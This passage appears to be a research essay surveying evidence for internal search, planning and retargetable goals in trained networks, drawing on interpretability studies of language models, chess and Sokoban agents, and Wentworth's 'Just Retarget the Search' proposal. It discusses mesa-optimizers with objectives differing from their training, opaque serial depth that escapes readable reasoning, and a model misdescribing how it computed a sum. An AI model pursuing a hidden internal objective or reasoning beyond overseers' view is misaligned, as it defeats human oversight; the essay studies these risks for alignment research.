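A small experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI chat models from 2023, tested this. Each option was an index and a list of digits, and its value was the digit at that index, counting from zero. For instance, (2, [3, 2, 1]) has the value 1, (0, [2, 1, 3]) has the value 2, and (1, [2, 3, 1]) has the value 3, so the third option wins. The models answered under three conditions:

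| Condition | Where the scoring can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model explains its working before it answers | In the text it writes | Both models did best here |
| Instructions, then the list, then a one-letter answer | At each option's own position | GPT-4-turbo managed it to some extent, GPT-3.5-turbo did not |
| The list, then instructions, then a one-letter answer | In the few positions after the list | Neither model could do it |

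The pattern fits the counting argument, but the last result is weak evidence about search. GPT-4-turbo did nearly as badly when asked for the value of just one option, with the instructions last, so it may have failed at reading off the digits and never reached the comparison. The experiment took a day and used untuned prompts. Both models had also been trained further after their training on prediction, and we can't tell from their answers alone how they reached them.

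Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) later found a related effect of order inside Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, they gave it tasks such as finding the fruit in a list. When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads compared a query meaning roughly "is this a fruit?" with what the network had stored at each item. The researchers copied that query into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. In 86% of such cases, the network chose the item that fitted the copied query. When the question came first, the same swap had little effect, because the network relied more on a mark it had already stored at each matching item.

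So Llama-70B can choose from a list it has already read, at least when the choice needs only a match. Attention suits this task because one head can compare a single query with any number of items using the same weights. The swap worked only 4% of the time for rhyming words. Llama-70B probably succeeded where GPT-4-turbo failed because a network works out that an apple is a fruit when it reads "apple", but nothing prompts it to look up a particular digit before someone asks for it.

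### How much depth does search need?

Complexity theory makes the cap on sequential steps precise. A fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that making the network wider is unlikely to get around this limit, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

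Deciding whether a route exists through a maze of one-way corridors is probably outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved this, but the alternative would overturn what most complexity theorists believe. The same paper shows that a transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the maze's size. The first round of computation finds every pair of rooms connected by two corridors, the second joins those routes to cover four corridors, and each later round doubles the length again. Ten rounds are enough for a maze of 1,000 rooms, and 20 for a million.

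The theorem therefore rules out a fixed-depth network that solves mazes of every size, but not one that solves every maze it is likely to be given. A network with 96 layers can run 20 rounds if each takes four layers and it has enough working memory to keep track of all those pairs of rooms. This example also shows that search can follow many routes at once, although people tend to picture it following one at a time.

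Extra blank tokens, known as padding, give a transformer more positions without more depth. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a transformer with a polynomial amount of padding can solve the problems in TC⁰ and no others. Padding would help the network that has to score eight options, because it could reuse the circuit at the extra positions, but a calculation with too many sequential steps still won't fit in a fixed number of layers.

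Looping adds the missing depth. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so a block of depth d that runs r times gives a computation of depth r × d (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, 2026). In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), researchers turned an ordinary pretrained model with 16 layers into a looped one. The first seven layers and the last five run once, and the four in the middle repeat. The researchers continued training the model to predict text, choosing the number of loops at random for each training step. One version averaged 32 loops. With 32 loops, a token passes through 7 + 4 × 32 + 5 = 140 layers of computation, though the model has only 16 layers of weights.

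A looped transformer is still a predictor, but two of the objections to search don't apply to it. It can reuse a function without learning it again, and it can take more steps by running more loops. Hubinger and colleagues expected shared weights and the ability to store intermediate results to make mesa-optimizers more likely. Results on small problems suggest that the extra depth is useful. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes work in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes that small recurrent models have also learned to solve Sudoku and plan routes through mazes. But a model can improve an answer by refining it repeatedly, without comparing it with any alternative, so these results don't show that the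 models search.

Looping can also make a model harder to train. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size, and describes recurrent models as fragile and hard to optimize.

The most capable models may not be much deeper than earlier ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that their version of this measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within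 a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the argument from limited depth still applies to those models. Sheffield and colleagues warn that some proposed designs, which pass unreadable internal states from one token to the next, could greatly increase this depth.

### Is search well enough defined to find?

Some people doubt that looking for search is worthwhile, because the word covers so many procedures. One method generates options at random and keeps the best. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a single option, while binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. Search can also run over things other than actions. A planner can start from a good outcome and work backwards, or look for the bottleneck that every route must pass through. NicholasKees and janus point out that a chess player may search through threats, because any good plan has to deal with them.

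A definition of search broad enough to include all of this requires little more than a process that updates a set of possibilities until it settles on one. By that definition, a thermostat might count as searching over "up" and "down". Even the steps are hard to tell apart, since merging two options gives the same result as changing one and deleting the other.

The dispute over gradient descent was partly about what "search" means. John Wentworth, who expects trained networks to search, said in the discussion that he meant any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. The post's author meant a process that evaluates many candidates, and thought it strange to call solving a set of equations "search". A network could easily contain the kind of general method Wentworth expects without evaluating many candidates.

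One response is to look for smaller steps that are easier to define, such as evaluating or eliminating an option. But a network might evaluate options in many places without those evaluations sharing a goal. Finding search therefore wouldn't necessarily reveal what a model's goal is, or even that it has a single goal.

A usable test would have to specify in advance the task, the options, one procedure, and where the network should store the options' scores. It should use problems the network can't have memorized. Failing to find the procedure would be evidence only against that procedure stored in that form, because a network might do the same job in a way the probe can't detect, as NicholasKees and janus caution.

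In the digit task, the three options have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the network picks the third. An experimenter finds the stored value of the first option and raises it from 1 to 2.5. If the network is comparing scores, it should still pick the third. If the experimenter then lowers the third option's value to 2 and leaves everything else unchanged, the answer should switch to the first. If the first edit merely pushed the network towards naming the first option, there would be no reason to expect its effect to depend on the third option's value in this way.

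## What search and look-ahead have been found inside trained networks?

Researchers who have looked inside networks that find paths, write rhymes and play chess have often reported planning or look-ahead. These words can mean several things. Suppose a language model is about to write a line of verse that will end in "rabbit". It might represent that word before the line begins, in a way that affects what it writes. It might represent both "rabbit" and "habit" and choose one. Or it might rate both words by some criterion and choose "rabbit" because its rating is higher. Only the last case is search in the full sense, where the model scores options and the choice depends on the scores, and it is the hardest to demonstrate.

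### Climbing a tree from the goal

Puzzles are easier to study than poems because the experimenter knows the options. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict paths through trees of 16 nodes. Each input listed the tree's connections, then a goal node at the tip of a branch, then the root. The network had to predict the nodes on the route from the root to the goal. It had six layers with one attention head each and was trained on 150,000 trees. It gave the whole route correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

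At the root, the right branch depends on a goal that may be several steps away. The network finds that branch by starting at the goal and climbing toward the root, which is simpler than following each branch to see where it leads. The first layer stores, at each node's position, the name of the node above it. Each later layer looks up the node above the one it has reached and copies that name to the final position, so six layers can climb five steps.

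If this account is right, the head in layer 4 only supplies the node three steps above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. When the researchers swapped each head's output between trees matched in this way, the network kept nearly all of its performance on routes of up to five steps.

For longer routes, the network uses positions whose contents are no longer needed, such as commas, as working memory. It traces other pieces of the route there in parallel and joins them at the end. When the researchers replaced the contents of these positions with those from another tree, predictions for routes of up to four steps didn't change, but predictions for routes of more than five steps got clearly worse.

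This is look-ahead, because the next node depends on nodes further along the route. But each node in a tree has only one node above it, so the climb involves no choice, and there are no rejected routes for an experimenter to find.

The last two layers also contain a shortcut that helps when a route is too long to trace. They raise the probability of the nodes just below the current one if those nodes branch further. This is closer to search in one respect, since it sorts several options by a criterion, but it covers only one step down and doesn't use the goal.

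A theoretical follow-up, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), studies single-layer transformers. These can solve the same kind of puzzle by writing out the path from goal to root and then reversing it, so they trace the path over many generated tokens instead of within a single forward pass.

### When a node has several parents

Working backward from the goal is harder in a graph where several connections can lead to the same node. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes transformers trained on such graphs. Each example gave a set of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and the transformer had to predict the next step on a route from the start to the goal. The main networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes.

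The training examples made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then designed graphs in which shortcuts didn't work and the required look-ahead distances were evenly spread. A network trained on these was almost perfect on new graphs. Another, trained on distances of up to 12 steps, also managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Ordinary text probably offers many shortcuts, so a language model may never have to learn a search that its layers could carry out.

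The successful networks worked on every node at once. At each node's position, they stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets. The sets' reach can double at every layer, as in the method for joining maze corridors. The researchers traced the attention operations behind 2,000 predictions and found that this merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks. It didn't appear in an untrained one.

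Here the network does have something like options, since it could compare what each neighbour of the start leads to. Each neighbour's score would be yes or no, depending on whether the goal is in its set. But the analysis only checked that information about the nodes on the correct route reached the final prediction. It didn't test whether the network evaluates the wrong neighbours and rejects them, so we can't tell whether it compares routes or just assembles the one that connects the start to the goal.

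The method also became harder to learn as the graphs grew. With eight layers, almost no training runs succeeded on the largest graphs. Larger models were no more reliable at learning to search graphs of 31 nodes. Letting the network write out its steps reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled with larger graphs. The networks were tiny, some with only 16 numbers in each position's vector, and the researchers say much larger models or looped ones might do better. The failures are therefore weak evidence about today's language models, but they show that a transformer can have enough layers for a search and still not learn it.

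The evidence from mazes is less direct. Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to solve mazes and found that they contained an internal map of the maze. A search would need a map, but a network that recognised familiar layouts and recalled which way to turn would need one too.

How far ahead a network computes also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a network's activity carries, before it produces any output, about the tokens it later produces. For strings that follow a simple artificial grammar, the activity mainly carried information about the next few tokens, while for path-finding it also carried a comparatively large amount about later ones. This correlation would appear whether the network had compared several paths or only traced one.

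### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained well beyond prediction. Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

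They used a separate model to break the network's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed its line so that it led up to "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" feature helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit.

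The researchers then tried to replace the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems by injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changing the same features at any position other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

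These experiments are good evidence that the model represents a future word and builds a line towards it. Two candidate words were active at once, so the model also had options. But the experiments don't show how it settled on "rabbit". The words "carrot" and "grab it" might simply have activated "rabbit" more strongly than "habit", through associations learned from text. In that case too, suppressing "rabbit" would let "habit" through. Injecting "green" bypasses whatever normally picks the word, so it tests only what the model does with a planned word once it has one.

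Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

The same model also adds numbers using learned shortcuts in place of the standard algorithm. To add 36 and 59, it follows two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses something like a memorised addition table to find that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Asking a model whether it compared several rhymes is therefore unlikely to tell us much.

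### How common is this in other models?

Anthropic's researchers could examine Claude in detail, but outside researchers have had to work with open models, and their results are more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose a strict definition, under which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word causes it both to write the word later and to write earlier text that fits it. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but this doesn't count as planning because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

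One study tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly predicted "a", making the features five times stronger made "an" much more likely. Strengthening random features did not have this effect.

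Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" is directly associated with "an" by changing the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features that deal with the choice of article. However, a chain of learned associations, from "accountant" to "needs an" to "an", would also fit this result. The experiment shows that a representation of the word after next affects the next word, which doesn't require the model to compare different professions.

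Rhyming requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half of the time. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom built the line around it the way Claude had. When the researchers pushed the models towards a particular word in ordinary prose, they saw some of this backward planning, and it increased with model size. The models may therefore be able to work towards a word they are given, even though they rarely do this unprompted in verse.

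Ma and Rui (2026) compared evidence from probes with evidence from copying activity between prompts in *Where's the Plan?*, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could predict the last word of the coming line from the model's activity at the line break, and in the largest model of each family they did clearly better there than at the first word of the new line. The researchers then copied the activity at the line break from one opening line to another with a different rhyme. If the model used that activity to choose its rhyme, the line it wrote next should switch to the copied rhyme.

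This worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where copying the activity at the most effective layer changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. That estimate comes from just five pairs of prompts, and its plausible range is 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same edit had almost no effect, but copying the activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These two models seem to refer back to that word when they produce the rhyme, which attention makes easy. The Llama model is more than twice the size of Gemma, so size alone can't explain the difference.

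Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Copying only what those heads passed along changed the rhyme 57% of the time. But their test counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the heads may carry only a sound ("must rhyme with *fright*"), which would help the model prepare the next line without choosing a final word such as "night" in advance.

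*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It finds signs of planning in rhymes and in answers to questions even in the smallest models it covers, though the signs are weaker there. Its measures include how early in the line a plan begins to affect the model's predictions, and how much it favours words that lead up to the rhyme. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different standards. A slight early push towards suitable words would count as planning in this study, but might not produce the carefully prepared line that Hanna and Ameisen were looking for.

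### Preparation or a useful by-product?

A network may hold information about later words without having computed it to help predict them. Wu, Morris and Levine give two explanations for such information in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). With pre-caching, the network computes something at the current position that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current prediction also happens to help later. For example, to predict the next word of a recipe, a network has to represent that the text is about cooking, which will still be useful ten words later.

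Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching, which is computing information at one position because it will help predict later tokens. They compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which prevents errors on later tokens from shaping the computation at earlier positions. If ordinary models depended heavily on pre-caching, the myopic ones should have predicted much worse. They found little sign of pre-caching in models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it mattered more in larger models. They also designed an artificial task that a network can solve only by pre-caching, and transformers trained on that task learned to pre-cache.

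A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The researchers trained a linear map to predict later tokens from the model's activity at one position, up to five tokens further ahead than the model's own prediction. At every distance, the map relied more on features that serve the immediate prediction than on pre-cached features, although the researchers had expected it to rely mostly on pre-cached ones.

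Rhymes may be an exception to this pattern, because the end of the line is unusually constrained. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies, but rhyming words about that far ahead were much easier to predict. In any case, a network can pre-cache without searching, because it only has to store something it will need later, such as the sound of a rhyme, and doesn't have to compare it with alternatives.

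### Look-ahead in a chess network

Looking ahead is more useful in chess, because a move that loses a queen may win the game two moves later. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate tree-search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. On its own, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

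Leela's training resembles a predictor's. Its developers trained the network to match the moves that a tree search, guided by an earlier network, had favoured. They also trained a second output, the value head, to predict who would win. The network therefore learned to pick moves by imitating the results of a search, much as a language model might learn to imitate the results of a person's deliberation. But Leela's training data came from a far stronger player than the average author of text, and all of it concerned one game.

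The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the third move ends.

To test this, they altered a piece so that the best move changed, then copied activity from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would on average have reduced it only to about 37%.

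They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Its attention pattern contains 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only the number for this pair to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a 50% probability to 18%. Other heads seem to help compute the third move's consequences. When the researchers blocked information about those consequences from spreading through the heads for the type of piece making that move, the effect was at least as large in 60% of puzzles longer than three moves.

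Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The network evidently represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, which they didn't test for.

### Two lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) collected 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about equally between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the square for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore represented both lines in the same forward pass, and the later moves in each affected its choice of first move.

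This is the closest thing to a full search in these studies, because there are two options, each first move's probability depends on a later move, and the final choice depends on those probabilities. But the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. Two separate pattern detectors, each responding to a familiar attack, would therefore produce the same result without any comparison before the last step. Cruz found that the head which carries information backwards seems to handle each line independently, which would fit either separate detectors or a search that evaluates two lines in parallel.

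Other results from the same study are mixed. The head works similarly for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a general method that the network can apply at different distances. But which heads matter depends on whether pieces land on the same squares and whether checkmate is near, as one would expect from a collection of specialised tactics. The opponent's replies also have little direct effect, although a player evaluating a line has to consider them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may just be obvious in these puzzles. Cruz concedes that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

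### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often finds a winning move but doesn't play it. It should play that move if it selects moves by how good they look after looking ahead. At each layer, they read out the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the readout from an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead mechanism worked in these puzzles much as it did in the ones the network solved, with somewhat smaller effects.

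The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with something quieter. In nearly half of these puzzles, it passed up a line that ended in checkmate. When the researchers ran the tree search that generates the training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the targets don't explain the mistake. The more likely cause is a habit of safe play that helps in ordinary games but hurts in these positions. Overall, the last layer improves the network's play, raising its rating in the researchers' tournament from 1,670 to 2,268.

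The researchers gave Leela's value head the position after the winning move and the position after the move that Leela had preferred. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it rated the winning move's position higher. The network can therefore produce a score that favours the right move, but its choice of move doesn't follow that score. It may not have the score available when it chooses, because each rating took another forward pass with the new position as input.

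Sandmann and colleagues then changed the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. This is strong evidence that caution was overriding the look-ahead, but it doesn't prove that the network holds a numerical score for safety. The researchers found the direction for this change by calculating what would alter the network's final preference for safer moves, and such a direction would exist whether that preference came from a score or from many separate habits.

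Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar result in language models from Halawi and colleagues (2024). When the prompt included false examples, correct answers could be read from a model's middle layers, but late layers overrode them. Anyone who finds a search halfway through a network therefore still has to check whether it determines the output.

### Planners trained by reward

Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found planning mechanisms in networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and showed that these mechanisms affect the networks' moves. These networks were trained by reinforcement learning rather than prediction, so they serve as a comparison for networks trained to predict.

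Researchers have also studied recurrent networks that play Sokoban. Like looped transformers, these networks can apply the same weights repeatedly before making a move. Finding a planner in one is good evidence that training can produce planners when the reward and architecture both favour planning, but much weaker evidence that training to predict text would do so.

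## Can the target of an internal process be swapped?

If a network plans, its planning machinery might work for only one goal or for many. A predictor could have machinery that works for many goals without preferring any of them. Researchers call a process retargetable if it can work toward a different target without changes to the rest of its machinery, and they have defined this property in two ways.

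In *The ground of optimization*, Flint asks whether a tiny change could give an optimizing system a new target. If a robot moves a vase to a particular spot, changing a few locations in its memory can make it carry the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling into a valley has no such memory, so we would generally have to reshape the valley to send the ball elsewhere. A tree is in between, because we would have to change the genetic code in all of its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

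Flint's square-root program is easy to retarget in this sense. Its penalty, (x² − 2)², contains the target as a single digit, the 2 being subtracted. If we change that 2 to a 3, the same loop settles at 1.732 instead of 1.414.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range as input and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process doesn't have to solve every problem, and the definition doesn't specify how it gets from the goal to the plan.

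These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a box contains two robots, one that can only take the vase to the kitchen and one that can only take it to the hall, and a switch that selects which robot runs. Flipping the switch is a tiny change that gives the system a new target, so the box is retargetable by Flint's definition. But neither robot can take the vase to the bedroom, and no part of the box takes a destination as input.

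### Why a search might take its goal as an input

Wentworth wrote his definition after finding that many people pictured search as generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. A program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle instead finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento and Portland, and builds on those.

Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is the same kind of problem as getting to Seattle, so the program can solve it by running the same procedure with a different destination, as long as the procedure isn't specific to Seattle. A map of 20 cities has 380 ordered pairs of start and destination, and one procedure that accepts any pair takes far less code than 380 separate ones. Wentworth therefore expects training to favour searches that take the goal as an input, provided that training favours compact solutions and the network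 has to solve a wide variety of problems.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the model can't easily reuse a procedure on one subproblem after another within a single forward pass. It can in a rollout, because every pass uses the same weights. If the model writes "first, get to Sacramento", every later pass applies those weights to text that contains the new goal. So if ordinary transformers do reuse a search on subproblems, many of the search's goals are probably in the text, where anyone can change them.

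### "Just Retarget the Search"

Wentworth's interest in retargeting comes from a proposal for making AI safe, "Just Retarget the Search", which he published a few days earlier in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that an AI will develop an internal concept for something we would want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the argument for mesa-optimizers from Hubinger and colleagues holds, and the AI develops a general-purpose search. The first assumption would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds in the same environment arrive at much the same concepts. Researchers would then find the concept and the search, and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

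This would solve the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network's own objective differs from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects researchers would have to write the target in the AI's own concepts and redo the work regularly during training, while the search was still forming. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that an AI's concepts for the things we care about could be very fuzzy.

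Wentworth adds that an AI without retargetable search may not be very dangerous. Retargeting the search is still the last step of his plan in *The Plan 2025 Update*.

Wentworth lists imitating humans as one possible target, and guesses that it is easier to express in an AI's concepts than human values are. If a network trained to predict human writing runs a search, that search may already have a similar target. Someone who replaced it with a target in the outside world would have built a world-directed optimizer largely from a predictor's parts.

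### Heuristics that serve only one goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the AIs we care about will contain a search of this kind. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans.

Narrowing 10^100 plans to a million takes about 312 bits of selection, and picking the best of the million takes only about 20 more. If someone changes the criterion used for that final choice but the network still generates plans for the old goal, it can only choose the least bad of a million irrelevant plans.

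Wentworth replied that search needn't mean generating plans and checking them, and pointed to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. At each step, A* explores from the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. This estimate is the heuristic, and a good one saves the algorithm from exploring most of the map.

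Shah answered that heuristics are very specific to the goal, so anyone who retargets the search has to change the heuristic too. Suppose a maze starts at (0, 0) with its goal ten squares east, at (10, 0), and a network has memorised every square's straight-line distance from that goal. We then move the goal ten squares north of the start, to (0, 10), without updating the memorised distances. If the search can first step east or north, g is 1 for both squares, but h is 9 for the eastern one and about 10.05 for the northern one, so it explores east first. It would still reach the new goal eventually, after wasting a lot of effort near the old one.

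Wentworth responded that a search can calculate its heuristic from whatever goal it has. One way is to relax the problem, which means ignoring some of the constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, so for a square at (x, y) and a goal at (a, b),

h(n) = √((x − a)² + (y − b)²).

Moving the goal changes a and b, which changes the heuristic. Wentworth adds that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, someone with a crowded calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip, a meeting or a workout.

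Shah then described two designs. In one, the whole network is a search for a single fixed goal, and gradient descent would probably fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the other, the network contains a search subroutine, and another part selects which problems to send to it. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. Shah found it unclear what anyone would retarget there, since the goal changes from call to call. Wentworth answered that the target to change is the one in the "outermost call". For example, a system on its way to Seattle may call the search for Sacramento, but only the request for Seattle should change. Shah accepted that a trained network could work like this, and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. But he still expected networks to be closely tuned to the domains they trained on, with search playing a smaller part.

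Shah didn't regard the second design as a mesa-optimizer, because it has no obvious objective of its own. A predictor could well have this design. If the same subroutine plans a thief's actions in one story and a detective's in the next, the thief's goal is no more the network's own than the detective's is.

They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with the ability to edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would pursue one thing single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal person. To show that people don't rely only on stored routines, he gave the example of Benito, whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned a separate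 routine for each. Wentworth concedes that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits.

Another commenter used Stockfish to argue that the best optimizers are hard to retarget. Stockfish searches through moves, and that part would work for other goals. But it owes much of its speed to heuristics for whether a move is likely to win, and those wouldn't help a player who was trying to do something else with its pawns. A table of solved endgames would be useless too, and someone would have to recompute it. (The commenter's own example was to maximise the largest number of pawns a player ever has. Every player achieves that before the first move, since nobody can gain a pawn, so a better example would be keeping as many as possible.)

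Wentworth's point about environments partly answers this. Chess pieces move the same way whatever the goal is, so anything Stockfish uses to work out which squares they can reach would carry over to a new goal, but its estimate of who is winning would not. Someone replying to the commenter accepted that training pushes towards specialised methods, but argued that the resulting AIs wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that generally intelligent ones pose most of the danger. The commenter countered that a general system can still be much better at some things than others. For instance, people could devote themselves to building large iron cubes, but they are far better at seeking status.

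### How to test for a swappable target

An experimenter can test for retargetability by changing only the part of the network that seems to hold the target, then checking whether the network reaches the new target about as well as it reached the old one. The experimenter should then add an obstacle, because the network might have stored a fixed sequence of actions for each target. Flint's robot could still get its ball past a barrier, but a stored sequence would fail. The network may also keep only some of its competence, as in the maze with the wrong distances, so it's worth measuring how much it loses.

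Two further checks would detect a system like the box with two robots. One is to try a target that rarely came up in training. The other is to disable the suspected planner and see whether performance drops on every target, since breaking one robot in the box leaves the other working.

The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained only to predict does well on a simple version of the test. Each puzzle had a new goal and a new tree, and the transformer nearly always found the route. It therefore takes its goal as an input, though from a much narrower range than Wentworth had in mind. It never chooses between routes, so a process can evidently accept different goals without searching.

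In that case the goal changed because the input did. Sen Sharma and colleagues changed a target inside Llama-70B when they copied its query for one category, such as fruit, into a prompt about another. The process usually kept its competence with the new criterion and a new list, although it only had to match items to a category and never had to plan. It didn't accept every criterion, since the swap almost never worked for rhyming words. (The injected rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to a swapped plan, because the model rewrote the line to lead up to the new word.)

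### Retargeting agents trained by reward

Other attempts to swap a target used agents trained by reinforcement learning, so they are only a comparison for predictors. Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. According to Bush's summary in *Searching for Goals*, the agent represented a feature that only imperfectly matched its real goal, and changing this representation could change its behaviour. That satisfies the first part of the test. To satisfy the rest, the agent would have to reach a new spot about as reliably as it reaches the cheese, and find another route if someone added a wall.

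Bush tried to retarget an agent in Craftax, a richer, two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Bush trained the agent, a transformer with about five million weights, on a billion steps of play, and then trained probes to predict its likely goals from its internal activity. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the raw observations, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's internal activity did not make it pursue other goals.

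Bush concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probes are weak evidence for this, because if the observations already give the answer, even a network that represented its goals would have little room to score higher. The failed steering is better evidence, but only against goals stored in a form the probes could find.

Changing the weights worked better. For each of several new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, Bush trained the agent for another 50 million steps while penalising large changes to the weights. Bush then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new task as the retrained one.

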